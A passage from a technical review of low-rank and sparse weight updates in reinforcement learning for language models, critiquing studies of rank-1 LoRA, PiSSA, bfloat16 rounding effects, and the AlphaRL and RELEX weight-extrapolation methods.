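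Other models needed more parameters. The mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-7B recovered only 29% of its gain with 196 parameters and 80% with 100,352. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

### A study in which rank 1 failed

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared more than a dozen ways of training few parameters and came to the opposite conclusion, that very small adapters, including rank-1 LoRA, hold back reasoning. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. They used DAPO to train it on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

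The averages they print are not the plain means of the six benchmark scores beside them, so the table shows both.

| Training | Printed average | Mean of the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |

The printed averages are about 6 points above the plain means for all the trained models but only about 4 points above for the untrained model, so the measured effect of training depends on which average is used. The printed averages show no gain from the rank-1 adapter and a 2-point gain from rank 32, while the plain means show a 2-point loss from rank 1 and no gain from rank 32.

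Either training damaged the model or the drop below the starting point is noise. A lack of capacity would not explain the drop, because an adapter that cannot learn anything useful can stay at zero and leave the model unchanged. Rank 16 also beat rank 32. Full fine-tuning gained only about 2 points by the plain averages, so there was little improvement for any adapter to match.

In the same study, replacing DAPO with GRPO at rank 32 lowered the reported average to 40.5, the same as the rank-1 average. Yin and colleagues describe the differences between algorithms as statistically insignificant. By that standard, the drop from rank 32 to rank 1 would be insignificant too.

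They attribute the failure to the adapter falling below a minimum number of trainable parameters, but their count for rank 1 is wrong. They list the rank-32 adapter at 1.55% of the model and the rank-1 adapter at 0.0015%. The correct figure for rank 1 is 1.55% divided by 32, or about 0.048%; they seem to have divided by 32 twice. The rank-1 adapter actually has about 14 times as many trainable parameters as the layer-normalization method in the same table, yet it scored lower, so parameter count alone cannot explain the ranking.

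### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the outcome.

| Experiment | Starting model | Learning rate for the adapter | Amount of training | Result for the smallest adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B base | Best of many | About 320,000 answers | Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | 10⁻⁵ | 500 steps | Rank 1 matched the training reward |
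| Morris and colleagues, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Best of seven | About 90,000 answers | 13 parameters reached 91% |
| Yin and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 10⁻⁵ | 1,024 steps | Rank 1 gained nothing |

The learning rate could explain why LoRA in general did worse than full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues used common settings for all methods, so LoRA probably had the same rate as full fine-tuning instead of one ten times higher. When they varied the rate for LoRA, they tried only lower ones.

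A learning rate that is too low explains the gap between ranks less well. LoRA usually divides the adapter's output by its rank, and Thinking Machines show that this makes adapters of every rank learn at the same speed early in training. A low rate should therefore slow rank 32 about as much as rank 1. Hugging Face also used 10⁻⁵ successfully at rank 1. In Thinking Machines' SFT experiments, the best rate for rank 1 was somewhat lower than for higher ranks, so the rate could even have been too high for rank 1. A learning-rate sweep at rank 1 on the distilled model would settle this.

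The starting model may matter more. A base model can gain a lot by learning to finish its answers, put them in the expected form and reason at greater length, and a very small weight change may be enough for that. The distilled model had already learned these habits from supplied text. Further improvement may require more varied weight changes, or may be too small to measure reliably.

The third possibility is that rank-1 adapters keep up at first and fall behind in longer runs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that low-rank adapters can catch up with full training "at least in the short run". Thinking Machines saw low-rank adapters fall behind in SFT after a number of steps that depended on their rank, but did not see this in reinforcement learning. Demonstrating it there would require a long run in which a rank-1 adapter first matches full fine-tuning and then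 stops improving while full fine-tuning keeps improving.

Too high a rank may also harm training. *Structure Over Scale* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes GRPO runs at moderate batch sizes in which performance collapsed permanently once the LoRA rank passed a threshold. The paper proposes that high-rank adapters have enough freedom to earn rewards through degenerate solutions that involve no coherent reasoning.

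But full fine-tuning has more freedom than any adapter, and the same paper reports a milder form of the problem there, so freedom alone cannot be the cause. The paper's explanation is that an adapter's structure matters more than its size. Step size could also be the cause, because an adapter whose output is not divided by its rank takes larger effective steps as the rank grows. Thinking Machines divided by the rank, tuned the learning rate, and reported no such collapse.

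### Starting from the largest directions of the original weights

PiSSA is a version of LoRA that initializes B and A so that their product equals the largest singular components of W, and freezes the remainder, W − BA. The model starts out unchanged, but the adapter holds the parts of W with the greatest effect on its outputs.

Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA on the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that Yin and colleagues used. They tried ranks 8, 32 and 64 and learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, for 200 steps each. PiSSA gave no clear advantage, and at the higher rates it often collapsed while LoRA stayed more stable. The results were similar on a Llama model at rank 64. In the study by Yin and colleagues, a longer PiSSA run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ ended with an average accuracy of 0.2%. Zhu and colleagues write that Thinking Machines expected further gains from PiSSA,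 but the Thinking Machines article only lists this as an open question.

Both groups explain this by saying that reinforcement learning naturally avoids the principal directions of the pretrained weights, so forcing it to use them causes failure. TinyLoRA's result counts against this explanation, because the method confines the whole change to the two largest principal directions of each matrix and still improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct substantially.

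A simpler explanation is that PiSSA takes larger steps. The product BA changes by roughly (change in B) × A + B × (change in A). In LoRA, A starts small and B starts at zero, so the second term is zero at first. In PiSSA, both matrices start large if the top singular values of W are large. The same learning rate then moves the weights much farther, which fits the collapses that Zhu and colleagues saw at high rates. TinyLoRA's learning rate, by contrast, was tuned separately for each size.

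Yin and colleagues also tested MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest singular directions of W. It also scored below the untrained model, at 18.0%. They attribute this to its near-zero starting values, which they think let the gradient pull the adapter back towards the principal directions. But ordinary LoRA starts from exactly zero and did not collapse, so this cannot be the whole reason.

### Does the adapter find the direction that truncation extracts?

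Ye and colleagues reported near-zero similarity between trained rank-1 adapters and extracted components in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two may still be related, because the formula they print would give a value near zero even for identical matrices.

Cosine similarity multiplies two matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two Frobenius norms. In the printed formula, the Frobenius norm of the entry-by-entry product replaces the sum. Take two identical 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in which every entry is c. The true similarity is 1. The printed formula gives

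(4,096 × c²) / (4,096 × c)² = 1/4,096,

or about 0.0002. It can equal 1 for identical matrices only if they have a single non-zero entry. If Ye and colleagues calculated what they printed, the near-zero result is uninformative. If the error is only in the text, the result may be right.

The angles they measured between the two write vectors and between the two read vectors are more useful, and they showed closer agreement on the output side, between the write vectors. The true cosine similarity of two rank-1 matrices is the product of the cosines of these two angles, apart from the sign. If the write vectors were 60 degrees apart and the read vectors 85 degrees, the similarity would be 0.5 × 0.087, or about 0.04. The overall similarity can therefore be near zero even when the write vectors agree considerably.

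It is also unclear whether the two models were trained on the same data. According to the main text, the adapter was trained on the dataset used earlier in the paper, but the experimental details list a subset of OpenThoughts, a different collection. Different data could lead to different directions regardless of the training method. Comparing two fully trained models that differ only in their random seed would give a baseline for how much agreement to expect.

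Ye and colleagues use the gradients to explain why the write vectors agree more closely than the read vectors. Let g be the error signal at the layer's output and x its input. For an adapter γbaᵀ, the gradient for the write vector b is γ(aᵀx)g, which points along g, and the gradient for the read vector a is γ(gᵀb)x, which points along x. They argue that the error signals are more consistent from token to token than the inputs are, so b settles on a common direction more easily than a does.

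The starting values could produce the same asymmetry. In ordinary LoRA, the write vector b starts at zero, so its final direction comes entirely from training. The read vector starts out random, and its first gradient is zero because b is zero. In the setup that Thinking Machines used, these random entries have a scale of about 1/64 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes each entry by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ an entry would need more than 1,500 steps in the same direction to move that far. After a short run at such a rate, the read vector would still be mostly random and could hardly match the extracted one. Starting with a random write vector and a zero read vector would test this. If the read vectors then agreed better, the asymmetry would come from the starting values.

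Yin and colleagues froze a rank-32 adapter's read vectors at their random starting values and trained only its write vectors. This adapter averaged 43.0, against 42.5 for ordinary LoRA, which suggests that the adapter may not need to learn its read vectors.

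## Measurements of the complete update's spectrum and sparsity

An adapter's update has low rank by construction, but full fine-tuning does not limit the rank. Full fine-tuning updates often leave most of the weights unchanged, yet have a numerical rank close to the maximum.

### Few changed weights, but nearly full rank

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as unchanged if it changed by no more than 10⁻⁵. In the paper's main table, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. Many of the models were trained with DPO or other methods that learn from supplied answers, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RLVR, and 86.0% of its weights were unchanged. The changed weights were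 spread over nearly all the matrices.

The paper also reports the average rank of the updates for four models, which was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. At 99.4%, the update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would have a rank of about 4,071. The measured rank depends on the threshold below which a singular value counts as zero, which the paper does not give.

A sparse matrix can have full rank. The identity matrix, for example, has only one non-zero entry per row. In a rank-1 matrix σuvᵀ, the entry in row i and column j is σuᵢvⱼ, which is zero only if uᵢ or vⱼ is zero, so every zero belongs to a row or column made up entirely of zeros. An update therefore cannot have rank exactly 1 if it has a zero whose row and column both contain non-zero entries.

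Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged weights mattered to training by repeating two runs with those weights frozen. One run used DPO and the other used PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with the weights frozen and 69.8% without freezing, so updating those weights was not necessary to reach the original score.

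The researchers also report that the restricted and unrestricted models' weights matched at 94.0% of positions for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights had barely changed in the unrestricted runs either. If the unrestricted runs left the same share of weights unchanged as in the public DPO and PRIME models (81.4% and 77.0%), the restricted runs reproduced only about 68% and 59% of the weights that had changed.

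### What 16-bit storage hides

These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Neighboring values therefore differ by about 0.4% to 0.8%. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding erases a change of less than 0.00006.

Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for their own full fine-tuning. At that rate, Adam would need about 60 steps in the same direction to change the stored value of a weight near 0.02, but a weight near 0.0002 could change after one step. Even if the training program keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, the downloaded weights contain only the rounded values.

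Rounding could also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no change in the layer-normalization weights, which rescale each layer's inputs and are often close to 1 in size. A weight just below 1 has to move by about 0.002 before the change is visible, which takes about 2,000 steps at that learning rate.

A fixed threshold of 10⁻⁵ also misses some changes. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 still counts as unchanged. They instead call a weight unchanged only if its values before and after training differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger one. Any two different bfloat16 values differ by more than that, so only identical values count as unchanged.

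*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed threshold to two of the same models. The results show how much the rule matters.

| Model | Unchanged, fixed threshold | Unchanged, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Using the exact rule, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The gap remains, but the SFT range comes from only three models.

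The share of weights left unchanged seems to depend more on the source of the training text than on the type of training. Mukherjee and colleagues found 91.2% of weights unchanged after SFT on correct answers that the model had sampled itself, but only about 7% after DPO on text unlike the model's own. In a GRPO run, removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model lowered the share only from 69.8% to 68.8%. The ranges for SFT and reinforcement learning also overlap among the models that Wu and colleagues examined, where one SFT model has 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement-learning model has only 46.5%.

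Sparsity also depends on how far training moves the weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They cite a similar finding from *RL's Razor* (2025), where most of it disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits. These results count against the view of Mukherjee and colleagues that training never changes most of the weights. Many of them probably do change, but by too little to show after rounding.

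### How rounding can raise the rank

Rounding can also turn a rank-1 update into one of higher rank. Suppose two rows of a weight matrix are (0.005, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.005), and training adds 0.00003 to every entry. This update has rank 1 because its rows are identical.

The gap between bfloat16 values is about 0.00003 near 0.005, so the change is stored there, but the gap is four times as large near 0.02, where the change is rounded away. The stored update has rows (0.00003, 0) and (0, 0.00003), so it has two equal singular values and rank 2.

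The effect can be much larger in a full-sized matrix. Suppose training adds the same amount to every entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and rounding preserves a random fifth of the changes. The top direction then has only about 20% of the energy, and the rest is spread over thousands of other directions. A common software default for computing rank counts every singular value above about 0.05% of the largest. By that standard, the stored update would have about 99% of the maximum rank, close to what Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

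This explanation is an inference from the number format, and neither they nor Zhu and colleagues tested it. The unrounded updates may also have high rank, since training adds up gradients from many tokens. Decomposing a 32-bit copy of the weights before and after rounding would show how much of the rank comes from rounding.

Rounding may also affect the experiments that keep only the top direction. At its original size, that direction has about a fifth of the update's norm after DAPO, so its entries are typically much smaller than the full update's. If researchers add it to bfloat16 weights and round the result, many of its entries will be too small to change the weights. That could be part of the reason the direction had to be enlarged to work, and repeating the test with 32-bit weights would show whether it is.

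### The shape of the spectrum

Rank counts tiny and huge singular values equally, so the full list of singular values is more informative. In Ye and colleagues' spectra, the values after the largest form an almost linear tail, and they took this as a sign that the tail was not random noise.

But random noise has a regular spectrum too. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the singular values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way down the list are about 64%, 40% and 20% of the largest. The values fall somewhat faster at first and then almost in a straight line. Adding one strong direction to such a matrix would produce much the same curve that Ye and colleagues describe. The curve's shape alone therefore cannot show whether the tail is useful, so researchers have to remove the tail and test the model.

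*GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also decomposed the update from full fine-tuning and described its spectrum as "heavy-tailed", meaning that it is compressible, with most of its mass in a few leading directions. Ye and colleagues use the same term to mean nearly the opposite, that the tail contains almost all of the energy.

The disagreement may partly come from reading similar curves differently. For example, if a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 0.5, the largest dominates the plot but has less than 9% of the energy. Neither paper gives energy shares. The norm share that Cai and colleagues reported after DAPO implies about 4% for the top direction, which is closer to what Ye and colleagues describe. Reporting how many directions it takes to reach 90% of the energy would make the two results comparable.

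Zhang and colleagues also compared dense random matrices with sparse ones and found that their spectra were nearly identical and relatively flat. Sparsity alone therefore does not concentrate an update in a few directions, so any compressibility in real updates must have another cause.

### Avoiding the principal directions of the original weights

According to Zhu and colleagues, RLVR avoids the principal directions of the pretrained weights. This is compatible with the finding that updates have a dominant direction of their own, because the two claims are about different matrices. For example, suppose the pretrained weight matrix W is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and the update ΔW is diagonal with entries 0 and 0.1. The principal direction of W is the first axis, and all of ΔW lies along the second, so the update has rank 1 and avoids the principal direction of W.

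The evidence that updates avoid principal weights is weaker than Zhu and colleagues claim. They approximated each original matrix using the singular directions with the largest singular values, and marked the largest entries of the approximation as principal weights. Fewer of the changed weights were principal weights than chance would predict, and more were small weights. However, principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides small changes to large weights, so even an update spread evenly over the matrix would appear to avoid the principal weights.

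They also found that the principal singular directions of W rotated little during RLVR and much more during SFT. Update size could explain this difference. A small ΔW can rotate these directions only slightly, unless their singular values are nearly equal. SFT updates are often far larger, so they can cause more rotation even without favoring the principal directions.

Zhu and colleagues obtained more informative evidence by intervening in training. They trained only part of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's weights and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

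| Weights trained | Accuracy after 320 steps | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal half | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Other half | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Random 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the principal half did only about 1.5 points worse than training the other half. Rounding may have contributed to this difference too, since large weights need larger updates before their stored values change.

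Zhang and colleagues directly measure how much of an update ΔW acts on an input direction v of the original matrix W, using the ratio ‖ΔWv‖/‖ΔW‖. They report this ratio for adapters but not for full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary LoRA scored 0.15 for both the largest and the smallest directions of W, so it showed no sign of avoiding the largest. PiSSA, which starts from the largest directions, scored 0.98 for those and 0.01 for the smallest.

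PiSSA nevertheless scored higher than LoRA in these experiments, averaging 23.4% over the four mathematics benchmarks, against 21.7% for LoRA and 24.4% for full fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, PiSSA also scored slightly higher, at 32.3% against 31.4%. Reinforcement learning can therefore train a model effectively along the principal directions, even if unrestricted training tends to avoid them.

### Do separate runs make the same changes?

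If reinforcement learning depends on one particular direction in each weight matrix, separate runs from the same starting model might produce similar updates. Researchers have checked for this similarity by comparing which weights changed and by comparing the updates themselves.

Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data. For each pair, they divided the number of positions that changed in both runs by the number that changed in either. This ratio, the Jaccard index, averaged 0.58 for the query matrix in one layer, against 0.43 expected by chance. The other matrices in that layer had similar averages. If two runs each change 60% of the positions, an index of 0.58 means that about 73% of the positions changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% expected by chance.

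Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern with DPO. When two runs differed only in random seed, about 60% of the positions that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with about 37% expected by chance.

Some of this overlap probably comes from rounding. Runs from the same model start with the same small weights, and changes to small weights survive rounding most easily. The estimates of chance overlap assume that all positions are equally likely to change, so they may make the agreement look more meaningful than it is.

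Zhu and colleagues tested whether the structure of the original model determines where changes occur by rotating some of its matrices without changing its outputs. In those layers, the overlap in changed positions with an unrotated run fell to chance level. But rotating a matrix also changes which entries the same update affects and how large the original weights are. Unless the researchers undid the rotation before comparing positions, the overlap could have fallen even if both runs had learned the same thing.

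Wu and colleagues compared the complete updates of two RLVR models at each of two sizes, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. At both sizes, the cosine similarity between the two updates was close to zero in nearly every layer. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models do not converge on shared principal directions.

The two findings are compatible because updates can change the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues also report how often changed positions overlap and how often the changes have opposite signs. The chance figures and opposite-sign shares below are calculated from their results.

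| Models compared | Positions changed in both | Expected by chance | Share of these with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | 11.5% | 3.3% | 49% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepCoder-1.5B | 18.5% | 6.7% | 10% |

In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the changed positions overlap more than three times as often as chance predicts, but the signs of the changes agree only about half the time.

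The second pair does not fit the claim that the updates are unrelated, because its signs agree at about 90% of the shared positions. If all the changes had the same size, the cosine similarity would be about 0.56. Wu and colleagues did not report the actual similarity for this pair. The same team developed both models, so similar training settings or a shared training stage could explain the agreement.

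Two updates can share a top direction and still have a cosine similarity near zero. Suppose the top direction has 19.3% of the norm in each update, as Cai and colleagues found on average after DAPO. If the two top directions were identical and the rest of the updates unrelated, the overall similarity would be 0.193², or about 0.04. Comparing the updates' top read and write vectors directly would show whether the runs share a top direction.

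Wu and colleagues also averaged the weights of the two 7-billion-parameter models. The averaged model scored 63.0% on MATH, below both trained models (72.5% and 80.1%) and the original model (71.5%). This suggests that the two updates interfere when combined, because averaging unrelated updates that acted independently should preserve some of each gain. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to the updates' near-zero cosine similarity, but cosine similarity does not measure interference.

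### How one direction can matter in a full-rank update

A single singular direction can produce much of an update's effect, even when the update has thousands of non-zero singular values. A direction's effect depends on its singular value and on how strongly it responds to the inputs the layer receives.

In a 4,096-by-4,096 update with a norm of 1 and a top singular value of 0.193, the remaining directions together have a norm of about 0.98. If they behave like random noise, they change the output by about 0.98/√4,096, or 0.015, for an input of length 1. The top direction changes the output by 0.193 times the cosine of the angle between the input and the direction's read vector, so it has the larger effect whenever that cosine exceeds about 0.08, even though it has only 4% of the energy. The cosine would typically be about 0.016 for a random input, but inputs from math problems may match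 the read vector much better.

The top direction also always moves the output along the same line, so its effects can add up over many tokens, while random changes point in different directions and partly cancel. Benchmark scores may therefore depend mainly on the top direction. Numerical rank counts every direction equally, so an update with a numerical rank in the thousands could have a functional rank of 1.

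The enlargement needed in the truncation experiments still suggests that other directions contribute as well, unless rounding had removed part of the top one.

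## Measurements of how the update grows during training

A weight update is the sum of several hundred small changes, one per training step. If the steps keep pushing the weights in one direction, the total movement in that direction grows in proportion to the number of steps. Unrelated steps partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A consistent direction should therefore become more prominent as training continues, and researchers could use it to predict later weights from early checkpoints.

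### The top direction's share over time

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, tracked the top singular value of ΔW during GRPO training. They divided it by the sum of all the singular values and called this an energy ratio. They did not square the values, so the smaller ones count for much more than they do in the energy share. For example, if a 4,096-by-4,096 update has 19.3% of its norm in the top direction and the rest resembles random noise, the energy share is 3.7% but this ratio is only about 0.4%.

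In full fine-tuning, the ratio rose gradually early in training, as expected if one direction is more consistent than the others. With LoRA, it reached higher values and kept rising. Chen and colleagues conclude that LoRA makes the top direction more dominant. But their adapters had rank 64, so the sum had at most 64 terms, while a full update can have thousands. If all the singular values were equal, the ratio would be 1/64 for the adapter and 1/4,096 for a full-rank matrix of the size above. A fairer comparison would use only the top 64 directions of the full update.

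### AlphaRL

AlphaRL, the prediction method of Cai and colleagues, extrapolates each matrix's write vector. It has four steps:

1. At each early checkpoint, decompose ΔW, take the top write vector u₁, and multiply it by the norm of the full update.
2. Measure the checkpoint's relative accuracy on MATH-500.
3. Fit a linear relation between the scaled vectors and these accuracies with partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that looks for the combination of vector entries that varies most closely with accuracy.
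4. Set the relative accuracy to 1, solve the relation backward for a write vector, and combine it with the latest read vector to get the predicted update.

Relative accuracy depends on the final model's score, which someone who stops training early would have to guess.

Cai and colleagues use the R² of the regression, calculated with unscaled write vectors, as evidence that the top direction evolves linearly. They report an R² above 0.96 in one place and an average of 0.914 in another. The appendix describes fitting the regression and calculating R² on the same checkpoints, with no held-out set. The introduction also reports an average error below 5% in predicting later states, but neither the section on linearity nor the appendix explains how they measured it.

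A high R² on the fitted checkpoints is weak evidence, because each write vector has thousands of entries and there are far fewer checkpoints. Suppose the vectors were pure noise, unrelated to accuracy. PLS weights each entry by its chance covariance with accuracy, so all the chance matches add up. With d entries and T checkpoints, the expected result is roughly

R² ≈ d / (d + T).

For 4,096 entries and 20 checkpoints, the formula gives an R² of 0.995. Real write vectors change more smoothly than noise, so this is not their exact baseline. Still, the formula shows that PLS can produce an R² near 1 when there is no relation.

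The regression also relates the vectors to accuracy, not to training time. In the DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 accuracy rose by 8 points between 5% and 10% of training and by less than 2.5 points over the second half, so a vector that moved linearly with accuracy would have slowed sharply.

Some matrices had irregular paths and a low R². Cai and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients. Another possible cause is that SVD can reverse the signs of both singular vectors from one checkpoint to the next, which would look like a sudden jump in the path. Cai and colleagues don't mention aligning the signs between checkpoints.

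They also added only the rank-1 components of selected matrices to the base model, and performance declined as they moved to matrices with lower R². This suggests that R² identifies the important matrices, but the type of matrix could also explain the decline. Feed-forward matrices tended to have higher R² than attention matrices, and Thinking Machines found that feed-forward adapters alone worked better than attention adapters alone.

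AlphaRL's predictions are better evidence than its regression. The table shows the results after 40% of training. The averages are recalculated as plain means of the six benchmark scores because several averages printed in the paper differ slightly from those means.

| Training run | After 40% of training | With AlphaRL | Fully trained | Share of remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 46.2% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 99% |
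| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 45.3% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, RLOO | 46.4% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B, DAPO | 54.2% | 59.8% | 60.9% | 85% |
| GLM-4-9B, DAPO | 53.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 82% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B, DAPO | 69.7% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAPO | 51.1% | 56.4% | 56.5% | 98% |

According to the abstract, AlphaRL retains over 96% of the final performance, but in the GRPO and RLOO runs the models already had about 88% or more of it before any extrapolation. In those runs, AlphaRL recovered about half of the remaining gain. It did better with DAPO, though it recovered only 46% of the remaining gain when extrapolating from 10% of the Qwen3-8B run.

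### RELEX

Wei and colleagues call their method RELEX. For each matrix, it finds the trajectory direction v₁ of the observed checkpoints and measures how far the flattened update at each step t, Δₜ, extends along it,

cₜ = Δₜ · v₁,

and fits a straight line, cₜ ≈ at + b. To predict the weights at a later step T, it adds (aT + b)v₁, reshaped into a matrix, to the original weights. The method uses no accuracy measurements.

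The trajectory direction is a weighted sum of the complete updates:

v₁ = (c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂ + …) / (c₁² + c₂² + …).

Nothing in this sum removes the smaller singular directions of the individual updates. If those updates are nearly full-rank, as Mukherjee and colleagues found for updates at the end of training, v₁ will usually be nearly full-rank too when reshaped into a matrix. So "rank-1" describes the path of the weights during training in RELEX, but the update matrix at each checkpoint in AlphaRL.

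When Wei and colleagues calculated v₁ from a complete 500-step run, its cosine similarity to the real update was 0.91, compared with only about 0.19 for the enlarged top direction from a finished DAPO update. The higher similarity makes it less surprising that a model rebuilt from v₁ keeps nearly all of the training gain.

The harder test is to calculate v₁ early in training and extrapolate. Wei and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on MATH for 500 steps and compared RELEX with several other methods. ExPO multiplies an early update by a fixed number. Weight extrapolation, from *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), draws a straight line through each weight's values at two checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on MATH. The extrapolation methods used 15% of training for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest.

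| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Full training | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| Weight extrapolation | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| AlphaRL | 67.3% | 80.7% | 85.0% |

RELEX matched full training on the two smaller models and came within about a point on the largest. AlphaRL's weaker scores are consistent with its own results from 10% of training. More surprisingly, ExPO beat AlphaRL on all three models, so multiplying an early update by a constant worked at least as well as fitting the update's top direction to accuracy.

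The models made most of their gains early in training. Using the first 75 steps, RELEX predicted models for step 100 that scored 67.8%, 79.6% and 83.7% and achieved 84%, 73% and 67% of the full gain. Extrapolating to step 500 added 3.8, 6.0 and 3.3 points.

Using more trajectory directions did not improve RELEX's score on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was 71.6% with one direction, 70.6% with five and 70.5% with ten. Fitting a line to each raw weight gave 70.7%. A cubic curve fitted to the coefficient gave 0.1%, while a small neural network gave 72.1%. Except for the cubic result, the differences are too small to confirm without repeated training runs.

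When RELEX extrapolated from a 50-step window, all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 84.7% to 22.7%, far below its untrained score. These results contradict Wei and colleagues' claim that RELEX can observe 50 steps and extrapolate to step 1,000 "with continued improvement". Longer windows fixed the problem for Qwen3-8B-Base but made it worse for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 78.3% at step 1,000 with a 50-step window and 50.9% with a 125-step window. If the weights followed a fixed line, more observations should have improved the prediction.

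### What a random walk would look like

A straight line fits RELEX's trajectory coefficient with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. Judging that figure requires knowing the R² that training with no consistent direction would produce.

Suppose each step adds an independent random vector with an average squared length of 1. With far more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of the updates at steps s and t is then roughly the number of steps they share, min(s, t). SVD finds the main patterns in this table of dot products. For a long run of T steps, pattern k has the shape

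sin((k − ½)πt / T),

and its squared singular value is T² / ((k − ½)²π²). The squared singular values add up to 1 + 2 + … + T, or about T²/2. The first therefore holds

(4T²/π²) / (T²/2) = 8/π²,

or about 81% of the energy, even though the walk has no preferred direction.

The first coefficient is proportional to sin(πt/2T), a quarter of a sine wave that rises throughout the run. A straight line fits it with

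R² = 12(4/π² − 1/π)² / (½ − 4/π²) ≈ 0.96.

So the baseline for R² is about 0.96, not zero. SVD produces this smooth curve by choosing its direction after seeing the whole path.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived a closely related result in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. Their method, principal component analysis (PCA), subtracts the average position before the decomposition, while RELEX measures every update from the original weights. For a random walk, the first component then accounts for 6/π² (about 61%) of the variance, and its coefficient follows half a cosine wave. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of 96/π⁴ (about 0.986). If RELEX had also subtracted the average, the R² for a random walk would have passed the 0.98 mark.

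Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the training of two image classifiers resembled a random walk with drift, meaning that each step also included a small constant push. In the RELEX setting, adding drift changes the first coefficient to sin(ωt/T), where ω is less than π/2. The ratio of the drift's squared length to the random part's squared length at the end of the run is

ω / (tan ω − ω).

R² reaches 0.98 at ω ≈ 1.35, where the ratio is about 0.43 and drift makes up about 30% of the final update's squared length. Under this model, an R² of 0.98 indicates drift, but most of the update could still be random.

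Wei and colleagues also compared the real weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those RELEX predicted from 75 steps. The same calculation for a random walk without drift gives similar values.

| Measurement | Real training | Random walk without drift |
|---|---|---|
| First direction's share of the top five, one matrix | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Similarity of predicted and real updates, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
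| Similarity of predicted and real updates, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predicted norm divided by real norm, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Predicted norm divided by real norm, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |

(The first row assumes that they calculated the shares from squared singular values, as is usual for SVD.)

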